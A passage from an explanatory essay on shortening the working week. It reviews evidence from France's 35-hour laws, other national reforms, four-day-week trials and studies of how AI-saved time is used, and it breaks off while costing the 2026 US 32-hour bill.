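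Minimum-wage workers fared worst, with extra job losses of around 8 per cent. The rules gave employers a reason to replace them, because a new recruit on the minimum wage earned 39 hours' pay, about 100 francs a month less than a colleague with protected pay. Replacing one worker with another leaves the number of jobs unchanged, so Crépon and Kramarz estimate that the 8 per cent corresponds to a fall of about 2 per cent in low-paid employment. The earlier rise in the minimum wage also makes it hard to attribute all of that fall to the shorter week.

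### What French economists expected from 35 hours

The government's own economists did not rely on the simple sum, which they called the "rule of three". Gubian, Jugnot and colleagues (2004), in *Les effets de la RTT sur l'emploi*, describe simulations from before the reform. For 13.5 million workers in private firms outside farming, taking 2.5 per cent, or one hour, off the week would create about 340,000 jobs by simple arithmetic. These are the model's estimates after five years, with each change taken separately:

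| Change | Effect on jobs |
|---|---|
| One hour off the week, with monthly pay falling in proportion | +308,000 |
| Hourly pay rises 2.5%, so monthly pay holds up | −145,000 |
| Output per hour rises 2.5% | −223,000 |
| Industry runs its equipment for 2.5% longer | +92,000 |
| Employers' social contributions fall by one percentage point | +56,000 |

Adding up all five changes gives 88,000 jobs, about a quarter of the simple sum. The total is approximate because they may interact, but it shows how much the result depends on the terms of the reform.

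The economists also worked out terms on which a 10 per cent cut in hours could pay for itself. If workers make up a third of the lost time through higher productivity, firms need about 6.7 per cent more staff. The state saves an average of €6,860 a year for each person who leaves unemployment, and uses the money to cut employers' contributions by 3.9 points. Firms can then afford to raise hourly pay by 6.2 per cent, which leaves monthly pay about 4 per cent lower than it would have been. Smaller rises over the next few years could achieve this without a visible pay cut. This argument is much stronger than the simple sum, and it explicitly requires workers to give up some pay.

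### The laws of 1998 and 2000

The first law, enacted in June 1998, was named after the labour minister, Martine Aubry. It offered firms five years of reduced social contributions if they cut actual working time by at least 10 per cent and increased staff by at least 6 per cent. Firms could also qualify by using shorter hours to avoid layoffs.

The second Aubry law, of January 2000, made 35 hours the legal week for firms with more than 20 employees, and smaller firms followed in 2002. Like the American threshold, it allowed longer hours if employers paid overtime, at a premium of 25 per cent. Firms that signed an agreement with their workers got permanent relief on contributions, worth 4,000 francs a year for each employee plus up to 17,500 francs for the lowest paid. The total for someone on the minimum wage was about €3,300 a year.

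The second law dropped the requirement to hire. It also let firms reach 35 hours partly by no longer counting breaks, or an existing sixth week of holiday, as working time. By September 2000 agreements covered more than 4.3 million employees, according to *Les 35 heures l'emploi et les salaires*, a paper by Dares, the labour ministry's statistical service. But at the end of that year 52 per cent of firms with more than 20 employees, mostly the smaller ones, were still on 39 hours.

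The effect on jobs is hard to measure because France did several things at once. Keeping the same pay for 35 hours instead of 39 raises hourly pay by 11.4 per cent, while the relief lowers the cost of labour, most of all for low-paid workers. The economy was also booming. France added two million jobs between 1997 and 2002, according to the Assemblée nationale's *Compte rendu* of a parliamentary inquiry.

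### The 350,000 jobs

According to *L'évaluation sous tension* (2023), supporters of the 35-hour week mostly rely on an estimate by Gubian and colleagues at Dares, who put the gain at nearly 350,000 jobs between 1998 and 2002, without obvious damage to firms' finances. Actual hours fell by less than the simulations had assumed, and pay restraint and state relief covered much of the cost. Bunel and Jugnot's *35 heures. Évaluations de l'effet emploi* (2003) found that employment rose by 6 to 7 per cent in firms that took the early subsidies and by about 3 per cent in others that shortened their week. It estimated that up to 300,000 jobs were created in all.

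These estimates compare firms that moved to 35 hours with similar firms that stayed at 39. But the firms that moved early chose to, and many promised to hire in return for money. They may have been expanding anyway, or may have been able to rearrange their work most easily. Employers that signed up under the first Aubry law increased their staff by 27 per cent between 1993 and 2000, compared with 15 per cent for those still on 39 hours, and part of that gap had opened before the law.

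Crépon and colleagues tried to adjust for such differences and still found that jobs grew 9.9 per cent more in the early firms between 1997 and 2000. Productivity, meaning what a firm could make with the same number of people and the same equipment, fell by only 3.7 per cent relative to the other firms. Working time should have dropped by 10.2 per cent, so people produced a good deal more per hour. Firms saved more from pay restraint and the relief than they lost from lower productivity, so their unit costs fell.

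By the test above, these firms hired mostly because labour had become cheaper for what it produced, not because they were dividing the same work among more people. Their growth may also have come partly at the expense of firms on 39 hours, which had to pay a faster-rising minimum wage without the new relief. Crépon and colleagues stress that they could not remove all these biases, and they looked only at firms that survived. But their result makes it hard to use the 350,000 jobs as evidence for work sharing.

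### Comparing firms by size

The law's timetable allows a better comparison, because firms with more than 20 employees had to comply two years before smaller firms. Estevão and Sá (2008), in *The 35-hour workweek in France*, compared the employees of large and small firms before and after the change. Total employment stayed the same, but more people changed jobs as firms dismissed workers who had become more expensive. Their earlier paper, *Are the French Happy with the 35-Hour Workweek?* (2006), treats second jobs as a sign that the law made some people work less than they wanted.

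*The Effects of a Shorter Workweek on Employment, Output, and Productivity* (Carry, Montialoux and colleagues, 2026) goes further by separating the effect of the shorter week from that of the relief. It uses tax and payroll records to follow firms with 22 to 48 employees in 1997 and firms with 10 to 18. Some covered firms had mostly full-time staff on good wages, so they had a lot of hours to cut and got little relief. Others had full-time staff paid close to the minimum wage and got a lot of relief. If jobs did worse at the firms that got little relief, the difference shows the effect of the relief.

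| Effect on covered firms by 2001 | Whole reform | Shorter week without the relief |
|---|---|---|
| Number of jobs | No change | −4% |
| Total hours worked | −6% | −9.5% |
| Value added (sales less bought-in goods and services) | −1% | −1.6% |

So the shorter week by itself destroyed jobs, and the relief saved about as many. Each job saved this way cost the state 63 per cent of a year's gross wage, before any savings on unemployment benefit.

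The 4 per cent is an average over all covered firms, and only about a third of them switched to 35 hours because of the law. The rest had already switched voluntarily or stayed at 39. For the firms that switched because of the law, the estimated loss without relief is about 11 per cent of jobs, with an error range of roughly 5 to 17 per cent. This estimate is more worrying than the average for a government planning a cut that every employer would have to make.

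Defenders of the 35-hour week can still raise three objections. First, small firms could also volunteer for the relief, so the comparison misses any jobs that volunteers created in firms of both sizes, and the zero in the table doesn't directly contradict the 350,000 figure. Second, the study ends in 2001, during a boom, which is a poor time to test an argument about weak demand. Third, a comparison between firms can't capture the effect of new recruits spending their wages elsewhere. Carry and colleagues partly address the third by comparing whole local labour markets, where they find losses similar to those from the shorter week alone. I expect that cutting hours at the same pay would give better results in a deep slump, but nobody has tested this with comparable data.

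### The Alsace-Moselle experiment

The best-known French evidence against work sharing, a 2009 study by Matthieu Chemin and Étienne Wasmer, turned out to depend on a programming mistake. The study compared the rest of France with Alsace and Moselle, which belonged to Germany from 1871 to 1918 and still have two extra public holidays, Good Friday and 26 December. Employers there could count these days towards the required cut in hours, and so reduce the week to only 35 hours 21 minutes, until a labour court in Metz ruled against it in October 2002. Chemin and Wasmer argued that if shorter hours created jobs, this region should have gained fewer jobs than the rest of France. It did not, and they concluded that the policy's effectiveness was doubtful.

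Godechot (2016), in *L'Alsace-Moselle peut-elle décider des 35 heures ?*, tried to reproduce the result and found the mistake. The statistical software treats a missing value as larger than any number, so a command to select people in firms with more than 20 employees also included everyone whose firm size was unknown. In four of the years, firm size was unknown for the whole sample. Once Godechot corrected this and accounted for the many residents who work across the border, hours had fallen as much in Alsace-Moselle as elsewhere, so comparing the two cannot show whether shorter hours create jobs. Chemin and Wasmer posted a reply and an erratum on their page *Débats sur les 35h*.

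Even without the mistake, the experiment could hardly have detected the reform's effect on jobs. Twenty-one minutes is about 9 per cent of a four-hour cut. If the reform had created 350,000 jobs among 13.5 million workers, the region would have missed a gain in employment of around 0.2 per cent, far too small to detect in a survey. Chemin and Wasmer accepted that their estimates were consistent with 155,000 new jobs nationally. Critics of the 35-hour week nevertheless cited the study in a parliamentary inquiry in 2014 and in a widely read book in 2016. Les Économistes atterrés' *A propos du bilan des 35h*, which defends the earlier, more favourable estimates, calls the study's conclusions fragile.

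### Germany, Portugal and three other countries

From 1985, West German unions negotiated a shorter working week, industry by industry. In a 1999 study, Jennifer Hunt compared these industries and found that actual hours fell almost as much as agreed hours, while hourly pay rose enough to keep monthly pay about level. But she found no clear gain in jobs, and possibly a loss.

Portugal cut its legal working week from 44 hours to 40 in 1996, at the same pay and without tax relief. Pedro Raposo and Jan van Ours studied whether the affected workers were more likely to leave or lose their jobs, and got mixed results.

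Batut, Garnero and Tondini (2022), in *The employment effects of working time reductions*, studied reforms in Portugal, Italy, France, Belgium and Slovenia between 1995 and 2007. Within each country, they compared industries where many people worked longer than the new standard with industries where few did. Hours fell and hourly pay rose in the more affected industries, but employment did not increase. Output per hour seemed to rise, but by too little to rule out chance. France and Belgium both subsidised employers, so results may have been worse than the average where the state gave no help. In a column for CEPR, a network of economists, they also say that trials among companies that volunteer may not settle the question either.

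### Short-time work

Short-time work is the form of work sharing that best fits the weak-demand argument. The employer cuts hours during a slump and pays only for the hours people work, and the state replaces part of the lost pay. Under Germany's scheme, *Kurzarbeit*, the state normally replaces 60 per cent of lost take-home pay, or 67 per cent for parents.

Suppose orders fall by a fifth at the firm with 100 people on $1,000 a week, and the state replaces 60 per cent of lost pay whether people lose their jobs or only some of their hours. If the firm lays off 20 people, the state spends $12,000 a week on their benefits. If it puts everyone on 32 hours instead, each person loses $200 a week and gets $120 back. The state still spends $12,000, but all 100 people keep their jobs on $920 a week, and the firm keeps people who know the work.

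German output fell by about 5 per cent in 2009, but unemployment hardly rose. Some of the credit goes to short-time work, in which firms temporarily cut hours instead of jobs and the state replaces part of the lost pay. Some also goes to agreements that let firms run down the overtime their staff had banked in good years. Hoover asked American employers to do much the same as short-time work in 1929, except that their workers bore the whole loss of pay. The French laws, by contrast, raised the hourly cost of labour and were meant to last.

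Nobody can be sure which jobs will recover under short-time work schemes, so the state may pay for jobs that the firm would have kept anyway, or tie people to a firm that has no future. The second risk is the more serious one if AI is the reason for the shorter hours. If software permanently takes over a fifth of a firm's work, the lost hours won't return even if orders recover, and the state would have to keep paying or let the layoffs happen later. Short-time work might still help by giving people time to retrain.

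### New laws in Latin America

Several Latin American countries are making larger cuts than France did, without the tax relief. Carry and colleagues list Colombia, Chile and Mexico. Colombia passed a law in 2021 to go from 48 hours to 42 and completed the last step in July 2026. Chile decided in 2023 to go from 45 to 40. It reached 42 in April 2026 and is due to reach 40 in 2028. Mexico decided in 2026 to go from 48 to 40 by 2030. All three require employers to keep pay the same when hours fall. A bill to shorten the week is pending in Brazil. In 2025, Spain's parliament blocked a cut that offered employers nothing to offset the cost.

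If pay stays the same, the Mexican law will raise the hourly cost of a 48-hour worker by 20 per cent, compared with 11.4 per cent in France. Judging by the French evidence, this should reduce employment. But employers have several years to adjust and can hold back pay rises in the meantime. In addition, more than half of Mexican workers are in informal jobs, which the law will barely affect.

It is too early to judge the new laws. Studies of two older cuts in the region found less harm than the French results would suggest, but they don't show that the cuts created jobs. Brazil went from 48 hours to 44 in 1988, and Gustavo Gonzaga and colleagues, using the same approach as Crépon and Kramarz, found no effect on the chance of losing a job. Chile went from 48 hours to 45 in 2005 after giving employers four years to prepare, and Rafael Sánchez found no effect on whether people moved into or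 out of work.

### Who gained from the shorter week

The best-supported effect is an increase in free time, although it is smaller than the laws imply. In the firms that Carry and colleagues studied, the average week fell by only about two hours relative to smaller firms, because some employers stayed at 39 hours and part-timers had less to cut. More than half of the staff who had switched to 35 hours thought it had improved their lives, according to labour ministry research reported in Personnel Today's *35-hour week has increased the quality of life in France*. Estevão and Sá find that women may have benefited from everyone moving to a shorter week together, but find no such gain for men.

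Hourly pay also rises fairly reliably when the week gets shorter, but usually not by enough to keep weekly pay the same. French full-time staff who stayed in covered firms gained about 4 per cent an hour relative to those in smaller firms. Keeping weekly pay unchanged after a cut from 39 to 35 hours would have required 11.4 per cent. The gain was well below that partly because many covered firms did not shorten their week, and partly because pay had slipped between the announcement and the start of the law.

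Carry and colleagues find that French firms produced about 2 per cent more with the same labour and capital, after allowing for changes in skills and scale. This productivity gain is hard to interpret because both better organisation and harder work may have contributed. In another survey reported by Personnel Today, 63 per cent of people felt more stressed at work and 67 per cent felt they had too much to do in too little time.

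I can find no modern national reform that reliably created jobs by shortening the working week at full pay, unless the state also made labour cheaper. The evidence that such cuts in hours destroy jobs is strong for France and weaker elsewhere.

The French law covered many of the professionals whom American overtime law leaves out, giving them extra days off instead of a shorter week. Estevão and Sá find signs that managers were worse off, possibly because they had to administer the new rules. But in firms that switched to the 35-hour week because of the law, managers and professionals gained jobs equal to about 2.6 per cent of the firm's 1997 workforce, while other employees lost about as many. Less skilled staff also bore 70 per cent of the fall in output through a smaller total wage bill, and the other 30 per cent came out of profits.

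## Office work, four-day-week trials and the time AI saves

Many French professionals took the reduction in hours under the 35-hour week as extra days off. A day off is easy to check, but it is much harder to tell how long a lawyer or programmer worked on a given day. This is one reason intellectual work is harder to shorten than factory shifts.

A factory inspector could see whether a mill was running, but office hours are harder to observe. An office worker may answer messages at ten at night, think about a contract on the train home and get nothing done for an hour at the desk. American employers don't owe exempt employees overtime pay, so they have little legal reason to record those employees' hours, and researchers mostly have to ask people how long they work. *AI and the Extended Workday* (Jiang, Park and colleagues, 2025) uses a national survey in which 37.5 per cent of Americans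 say they usually work exactly 40 hours a week. Some of them do, but others are probably just reporting the standard workweek.

Output also depends less closely on hours in office work than in factory work. A power loom that ran for half the day made about half the cloth. A programmer may find a fault in ten minutes or miss it for a week, and a tired analyst may spend the last hour of the day making mistakes that someone has to fix the next morning. This gives employers some room to cut hours without losing output. But if a manager sets tasks and deadlines, a shorter official week changes little unless the tasks are reduced too, because people will finish them at home.

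Office work is hard to divide because handing over knowledge takes time. Suppose each pair of people on a project needs an hour a week together to keep each other informed. On a team of four working 40 hours each, every person spends three hours on this, which leaves 148 of the team's 160 hours for the project itself. Five people working 32 hours each also work 160 hours in total, but each spends four hours keeping colleagues informed, so only 140 are left.

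Some jobs, which the economist Claudia Goldin calls "greedy", pay much more per hour to people who work long or unpredictable hours. A client who calls on a Sunday wants the lawyer who knows the case, and the firm gets less from a substitute who has to be briefed first. A lawyer who works 60 hours a week may therefore earn well over twice as much as one who works 30. Goldin contrasts this with pharmacy, where standard medicines and computer records let one pharmacist take over from another, and part-timers earn nearly as much per hour as full-timers. AI that keeps good records of a project might let office workers take over from one another too, which would make it easier to share their work but also easier to replace them.

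Alexander Bick and colleagues find that, across all American jobs, hourly pay rises with the length of the week until about 50 hours and then falls. *Should Friday be the New Saturday?* (Jarosch, Pilossoph and Swaminathan, 2025) repeats the analysis for Germany and finds the peak at about 35 hours. Part of the American rise occurs because more productive people tend to work longer, so one person's hourly pay would rise less with extra hours than the averages suggest.

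A pay penalty for short hours may help keep the standard workweek from changing. Ma's *The 40-Hour Work Week* models an economy in which people who work fewer than a set number of hours earn less per hour. Workers in the model respond to changes in pay mostly by taking or leaving a job, and hardly adjust their weekly hours. If real labour markets work like this, individuals won't gradually choose shorter weeks as they get richer, and shortening the week will require changing the standard itself.

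### The six-country trial

A four-day week here means about 32 hours at unchanged weekly pay, not a compressed week of 40 hours in four days. *Assessing health, wellbeing, and working life impacts of a 4-day week* explains the usual formula, "100–80–100", under which staff receive 100 per cent of their pay for 80 per cent of their hours and maintain 100 per cent of their earlier performance.

The largest trial of a four-day week so far is a 2025 study by Wen Fan, Juliet Schor and two colleagues. For six months, they followed 2,896 employees at 141 organisations in the United States, Canada, Britain, Ireland, Australia and New Zealand, according to Dolan's *Large-scale trial finds four-day workweek improves employee well-being and physical health* (2025). The comparison group had only about 290 employees, at 12 organisations that had been interested in a four-day week but did not go ahead,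 according to HealthDay.

The employers spent about eight weeks preparing by cutting unnecessary meetings and other low-value work, according to Scientific American's *The Biggest Trial Yet Confirms Four-Day Workweek Makes Employees Happier*. Common Dreams' *Largest Trial Yet Finds Four-Day Workweek Boosts Worker Well-Being* reports that 4 Day Week Global, a nonprofit, had invited the researchers to study the results.

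Average working time fell by about five hours a week, while it hardly changed in the comparison group. A full-time worker going from 40 hours to 32 would work eight fewer. Some people cut their hours by that much or more, and others by much less, so the results are closer to a test of a 35-hour week than of a 32-hour one.

The Jerusalem Post reports that burnout fell from 2.83 to 2.38 on a scale of 1 to 5, and job satisfaction rose from 7.07 to 7.59 on a scale of 0 to 10. Mental and physical health improved less. Fan and her colleagues found no such changes in the comparison group. People whose hours fell most reported the largest gains. The main reasons seem to be better sleep, less fatigue and a stronger sense of being good at the job.

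The evidence on output is much weaker, because the study did not analyse company-wide productivity. Someone who goes from 40 hours to 35 has to produce 14 per cent more per hour to get the same amount done, and someone who goes to 32 needs 25 per cent more. Fan told Dolan that revenue, resignations and sick days had improved at the companies, but the paper doesn't report these figures, and she accepts that seasonal or longer-term trends could explain some of the change. About 90 per cent of the organisations kept the four-day week, which suggests that their managers saw no serious damage but doesn't show that output held up.

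The organisations had volunteered, and Fan thinks they were probably more confident than most that a four-day week would work for them. Comparing them with employers that had also been interested removes part of this problem. But those employers dropped out for various reasons, and one that dropped out because it was short of staff, for example, might have had a worse six months anyway.

The results also rely on employees' own reports, and employees knew that good results might help them keep their day off. The improvements were still there after twelve months, so they weren't just excitement about a new schedule. However, only the trial organisations took part in the twelve-month survey, and employees who wanted to keep the day off still had a reason to give positive answers.

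About 65 per cent of the participants were women, most were white graduates, and most of the employers were in professional services or the non-profit sector. The trial is therefore a fairly good guide to intellectual work but a poor one to factories and shops. In the Science Media Centre's *Global study finds 4-day work week linked to improved wellbeing*, two outside experts raised further cautions. Dougal Sutherland, a psychologist, doubted that cutting hours without the coaching would have the same effect. Paula O'Kane, of the University of Otago, pointed out that non-profits often offer flexibility in place of higher pay.

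Other studies of shorter hours at full pay have had similar results. The review *Exploring the health and well-being benefits of reduced working hours* found significant improvements in work–life balance in all 11 studies that measured it, in mental health in 9 of 11, and in general health and well-being in 7 of 12.

None of this is evidence for work sharing, since employers who get the same output from the same staff don't need to hire. Schor argues separately that, with AI, everyone could work less instead of some people losing their jobs. The extra output per hour would then come from AI rather than from fewer meetings, and employers would have to give up the money they could save by cutting staff.

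### What Iceland's agreements changed

Between 2015 and 2019, Reykjavík's city council and Iceland's national government ran trials of shorter hours that grew to include about 2,500 staff, more than 1 per cent of the country's workforce. Most went from 40 hours a week to 35 or 36 at the same pay. This was a much smaller cut than a move to a four-day week, which is how campaigners sometimes describe it. The research organisations Alda and Autonomy, which favour shorter hours, reported in 2021 that staff felt better and that services did not get worse.

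Icelandic unions then negotiated shorter hours in agreements from 2019 onwards. The often-repeated figure that 86 per cent of the country's workers benefited includes people who only gained the right to negotiate a cut. The guaranteed reduction was about 45 minutes a week for many private-sector office and shop workers and 65 minutes for most public employees on daytime hours. Public workplaces could cut the week to 36 hours if managers and staff agreed on how to reorganise the work, which often meant giving up fixed breaks.

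Public-sector shift workers generally got larger cuts in hours, and hospitals and similar services needed extra staff to cover the missing time. Shorter hours therefore created jobs mainly where work has to be staffed around the clock, as at Kellogg's. Office workers were expected to do the same work in slightly less time. Iceland also had the advantage that about nine in ten employees belong to a union, which is true of few other countries.

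### Four things that can happen to saved time

Suppose an AI tool lets a team of ten people, each working 40 hours a week, do their present work in 10 per cent less time. The saved time can have four different results, which people often fail to distinguish when they say that AI "saves time".

| Outcome | Staff and weekly hours | Useful output |
|---|---|---|
| More output | Ten people, 40 hours | Up 11% |
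| Shorter hours | Ten people, 36 hours | Unchanged |
| Fewer staff | Nine people, 40 hours | Unchanged |
| Extra work | Ten people, 40 hours or more | Up by less than 11%, because checking AI's work and meeting new demands use up the time |

Danish workers have mostly put the time they save with AI chatbots into other work. For *Still Waters, Rapid Currents* (2026), Humlum and Vestergaard surveyed 25,000 people at 7,000 workplaces in late 2024, covering eleven occupations in which chatbots can save time, including software developers, accountants, legal professionals and teachers. Among chatbot users, 85 per cent said they spent saved time on other tasks, and about 30 per cent spent some of it doing more of the same task. Fewer than 10 per cent took extra breaks or leisure.

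Humlum and Vestergaard also linked the answers to official records of pay and hours up to December 2024, two years after the launch of ChatGPT. They compared changes in pay and hours since the launch between chatbot users and similar people who did not use chatbots. The differences were close to zero, even for people who used chatbots every day. The estimates rule out average effects larger than 2 per cent, which for hours is about 45 minutes in a 37-hour week.

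One reason is that the time savings were small. In an earlier version of the study, Humlum and Vestergaard (2025) estimated them at an average of 3 per cent of working time, or a little over an hour a week, and found that little of the gain was passed on in wages. Without higher pay, there is no income effect to lead workers to choose a shorter week.

Some of the time AI saves goes into work that AI creates. About 17 per cent of chatbot users whose employers promoted the tools had taken on entirely new tasks, compared with about 8 per cent of those whose employers did not. More than a third of the new AI-related tasks consisted of checking AI's output or dealing with ethics and compliance. One in ten teachers who had never used a chatbot also reported extra work, largely from monitoring and responding to their students' use of AI.

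It is less clear whether AI has led employers to cut staff. Employment of early-career workers has fallen in occupations exposed to AI in both Denmark and the United States. But Humlum and Vestergaard find that Danish workplaces that encouraged chatbot use did not cut these jobs any more than other workplaces did. Their method can't detect a change that affects both groups equally, such as employers everywhere hiring fewer juniors because they expect AI to do the work later. They also cite a 2026 study by Yotzov and colleagues, which found that firms widely use generative AI but report little effect on employment so far.

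A large randomised experiment gives the most encouraging evidence for shorter hours. Dillon, Jaffe and colleagues (2025), in *Shifting Work Patterns with Generative AI*, studied 7,137 knowledge workers at 66 firms, some of whom got an AI tool inside their email, meeting and writing software. In the second half of the six-month experiment, people who used it spent two hours less on email each week and worked less outside regular hours. Because access to the tool was assigned at random, differences in how keen or well organised workers were can't explain the result. But six months may be too short for managers to raise their expectations, particularly when only some of the staff have the tool.

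AI seems to have had the opposite effect at a 200-person American technology company, where Xingqi Maggie Ye and Aruna Ranganathan spent eight months observing and interviewing staff. Counts, writing for the Haas business school at Berkeley, reports that employees worked faster, took on a wider range of tasks and worked during more hours of the day, often without being asked. The study covers a single company and has no comparison group, but it shows how a tool that makes each task quicker can still lengthen the day, because people attempt things they would previously have left to someone else.

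### Do jobs exposed to AI have longer hours?

Jiang and colleagues looked for longer workdays across the American economy, using diaries in which about 124,000 people each recorded a single day in 15-minute steps between 2004 and 2023. To measure each occupation's exposure to AI, they had a language model compare the occupation's official task descriptions with the texts of about 9,000 influential AI patents. They then compared an occupation at the 75th percentile of exposure with one at the 25th.

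Over the whole period, people in the more exposed occupation worked 2.25 more hours a week. About half of that gap remained when the comparison was limited to changes within the same occupation. After ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, the same difference in exposure was associated with an increase of 3.75 hours. The leisure people lost was mostly relaxing, socialising and travel.

They offer three explanations, all of which bear on whether the old precedent still works. AI can make an hour of work more valuable, which gives people a reason to work longer. It can also help employers monitor staff. When the pandemic sent people home in 2020, hours rose more in remote-friendly jobs that were more exposed to AI monitoring technology. The third explanation is workers' weak bargaining power. Days lengthened most where a few employers dominated local hiring and in competitive product markets, where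 customers received most of the gain and firms had less to share with workers.

The figure of 3.75 hours is hard to take at face value. It is about a tenth of average working time, and the data end in 2023, when many people were only starting to use chatbots. Office work was also still changing after the pandemic, which may have affected occupations exposed to AI more than others. The sample includes some unemployed people, whose working time is zero, so part of the effect could reflect who had a job rather than how long people worked. People in exposed jobs may also not use AI themselves. The patents go back to 2000 and include technologies such as automatic text completion, so the longer-run result is partly about ordinary software.

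The Danish study is better evidence on the effect of using chatbots, because it compares users with similar non-users. But it could miss unpaid evening work that a diary would record and official records don't. The two results are compatible if AI adds unrecorded work without changing contracts, although Dillon and colleagues found less evening work. None of these studies found that AI shortened the standard workweek. But they mostly cover the chatbots of 2023 and 2024, and AI can now do much more of an office job without help. If AI saved more time, employers would find it harder to fill that time with other tasks, and may have to choose between shorter hours and fewer staff.

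### Why one firm keeps long hours

Competition between firms can keep hours long even if most people would prefer every firm to cut them. Dasdan models this as a version of the prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by not cooperating, whatever the other does, but both do worse than if they had cooperated. When output per hour rises, each firm can shorten the week and keep its output constant, or keep its hours and produce more. In the model, total spending in the market is fixed, so a firm that produces more takes sales from the others.

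Here is an example with invented numbers. Two equal firms share a market worth $200 million a year, and AI lets both produce 25 per cent more per hour. A firm that cuts its week from 40 hours to 32 at the same pay produces as much as before, while a firm that stays at 40 produces 25 per cent more. The firms split sales in proportion to their output. Each firm values the shorter week at $4 million a year, because fewer people quit and staff accept smaller pay rises.

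| | The other firm cuts to 32 hours | The other firm stays at 40 hours |
|---|---|---|
| This firm cuts to 32 hours | $104 million | $93 million |
| This firm stays at 40 hours | $111 million | $100 million |

This firm does better by staying at 40 hours in both columns. The other firm faces the same choice, so both stay at 40 and get $100 million, although both would have got $104 million with a shorter week. A firm would cut hours by itself only if it valued the shorter week at more than about $11 million. The incentive to keep long hours grows with the number of competitors. If ten equal firms shared a $1 billion market, each would still start with $100 million, but a firm that kept long hours while the other nine cut theirs would get $122 million.

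A law or an industry-wide agreement could solve this problem by shortening hours at all the firms at once. That is a better argument for legislation than the claim that shorter hours create jobs, which the French evidence doesn't support. But customers would lose from an agreement to hold output down, because they get 25 per cent more for the same money if both firms stay at 40 hours. Foreign firms outside the agreement could also take the sales, as British mill owners feared in the 1830s.

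Dasdan verified the mathematics with proof-checking software, but this does not show how well the assumptions fit real firms. Jiang and colleagues' finding that working days lengthened more in competitive markets fits the model. But most employers in the six-country trial kept the four-day week without waiting for their competitors. They may have valued lower turnover and easier recruitment enough to act alone, and many were non-profits, which have less reason to worry about losing sales.

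Workers can get stuck in the same way inside a firm. George Akerlof described this "rat race" in 1976. If a law firm can't observe which junior lawyers are the most committed, it may judge them by their hours. Someone who would prefer to work 45 hours a week then works 60 to avoid looking less committed than colleagues who work 60. Jarosch and colleagues cite a 1996 study by Renée Landers and others that found evidence of this at law firms. If AI makes it harder to see who contributed what, firms could rely even more on long hours as a signal of commitment.

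### The estimate of a 37-hour optimum

In November 2026, *What's the ideal workweek?* (Broderick, 2026) reported an estimate by economists at Duke University that the best length for the workweek in Germany is about 37 hours. Jarosch and colleagues first published the estimate in March 2025. They base it on a long-running survey that asks Germans how many hours they would choose to work if their income changed with their hours.

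In 2019, full-time workers in the survey worked 42.7 hours a week on average and wanted 37.5. More than two-thirds wanted to work less, and fewer than one in ten wanted to work more. The gap was widest for people with long hours and high incomes, and wider for white-collar than for blue-collar workers.

To put a value on the gap, Jarosch and colleagues assume that a worker's well-being is log(*c*) − *βh*³/3, where *c* is weekly take-home pay, *h* is weekly hours and *β* measures how much that person dislikes work. If hourly pay is constant, well-being is highest at the hours where *β* = 1/*h*³, so they can calculate each person's *β* from the survey answer. For someone who wants to work 37 hours, *β* is 1/37³.

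A person who works 42 hours a week, wants to work 37 and takes home €12 an hour would lose €60 a week by moving to 37 hours. The formula implies that she would accept that loss and pay about €12 more for the shorter week. This extra amount rises quickly with the gap between actual and preferred hours. Someone who works 50 hours and wants 40 would pay about €43 on top of the lost earnings.

Jarosch and colleagues then simulate lowering a legal limit on hours step by step from 48 to 30. At each step, some people get closer to the hours they want and others have to work less than they would like. The total benefit peaks at about 37 hours, and even a 32-hour limit leaves workers slightly better off than they are under the current limit. The estimated gain was 0.8 to 1.6 per cent of GDP in the first version of the paper and is 0.6 to 1.2 per cent in the current abstract. College-educated workers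 gain almost twice as much as those with vocational training, so the policy would benefit better-off people most.

These figures count only the benefit to workers. When people work less, the government also collects less tax and owners earn less from their capital. If output per hour stays the same, Jarosch and colleagues find that these losses outweigh the benefit at any weekly limit below 43 hours. If output per hour rises as much as the pay pattern across German workers suggests, the best limit is 36 hours and the gain is nearly 4 per cent of GDP. The best limit therefore depends mostly on whether people produce more per hour in a shorter week, which the six-country trial didn't measure.

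The estimate is also a poor guide to the United States. Jarosch and colleagues surveyed Americans in April 2024 and found that a much larger share wanted longer hours than in Germany. The German workers said what they would choose if their pay fell along with their hours, so their answers don't show how much they would want a four-day week at unchanged weekly pay, or who should pay for it.

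## The 32-hour proposals of 2026

Two American proposals differ on who should pay for a 32-hour week. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Mark Takano want a law that would put the cost on employers. OpenAI wants employers to try the shorter week voluntarily, with some kind of incentive, as AI frees up time. Both cite President Roosevelt's New Deal of the 1930s as a precedent.

### The Thirty-Two Hour Workweek Act

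Takano first introduced the bill in 2021, and he and Sanders reintroduced it on 8 September 2026. It would lower the overtime threshold in the 1938 law from 40 hours to 32. Sanders's earlier version, the U.S. Senate's *Thirty-Two Hour Workweek Act* (2024), would lower the threshold to 38 hours at least 180 days after enactment, then by two more hours in each of the next three years. Employers would also owe time and a half after eight hours in a day and double pay after twelve. According to Walker's *Bernie Sanders Reintroduces Bill to Make 32-Hour Workweek New Federal Standard* (2026), the 2026 bill follows the same plan.

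Federal law does not now require daily overtime pay, so the bill's daily overtime rule would matter even to people with fairly short weeks. Someone who works three 12-hour shifts at $20 an hour now earns $720. Under the bill, four hours of each shift would be overtime, and the week would pay $840. An employer would owe eight hours of overtime for a week of four ten-hour days, the same as for five eight-hour days.

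The bill also forbids employers to "reduce the total workweek compensation rate" or any benefit because of the change. Walker takes this to mean that someone who goes from 40 hours to 32 must get the same weekly pay. In 2024, HuffPost's *Bernie Sanders Proposes 32-Hour Workweek As New U.S. Standard* described this clause as a difference between Sanders's bill and Takano's, but Takano's 2026 text includes it.

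Sen. Bernie Sanders's office, in *Sanders, Takano Reintroduce Bill to Move Toward 32-Hour Workweek*, presents the bill as the next step in a history that runs from 70-hour weeks through the eight-hour strikes of the 1880s to the 1938 law. But most of the fall in hours came before that law, and the strikes of 1886 mostly failed. People's Policy Project (2026), a left-wing think tank, credits the New Deal as a whole with making 40 hours standard. This fits the evidence better, because the New Deal included the hours pledge of 1933.

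Sanders told a 2024 hearing, published as the Senate HELP Committee's *Workers Should Benefit from New Technology and Increased Productivity* (2024), that the Senate had last held a hearing on a shorter workweek in 1955. Walter Reuther, president of the United Auto Workers, said then that automation should make a four-day week possible "within a very few years". Seventy years later, the four-day week is still not standard. Sanders treats this as proof that Congress has to act, but it is also a reason to doubt predictions that a new technology is about to shorten the week.

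### What 32 hours would cost an employer

A worker who earns $800 for 40 hours makes $20 an hour. To earn $800 in 32 hours, she needs $25 an hour. If her employer then wants her for 40 hours, the last eight cost $37.50 each and the week costs $1,100. The table shows her case at each of the bill's four steps. The last column shows how much more she would have to produce per hour to do 40 hours' work in the shorter week.

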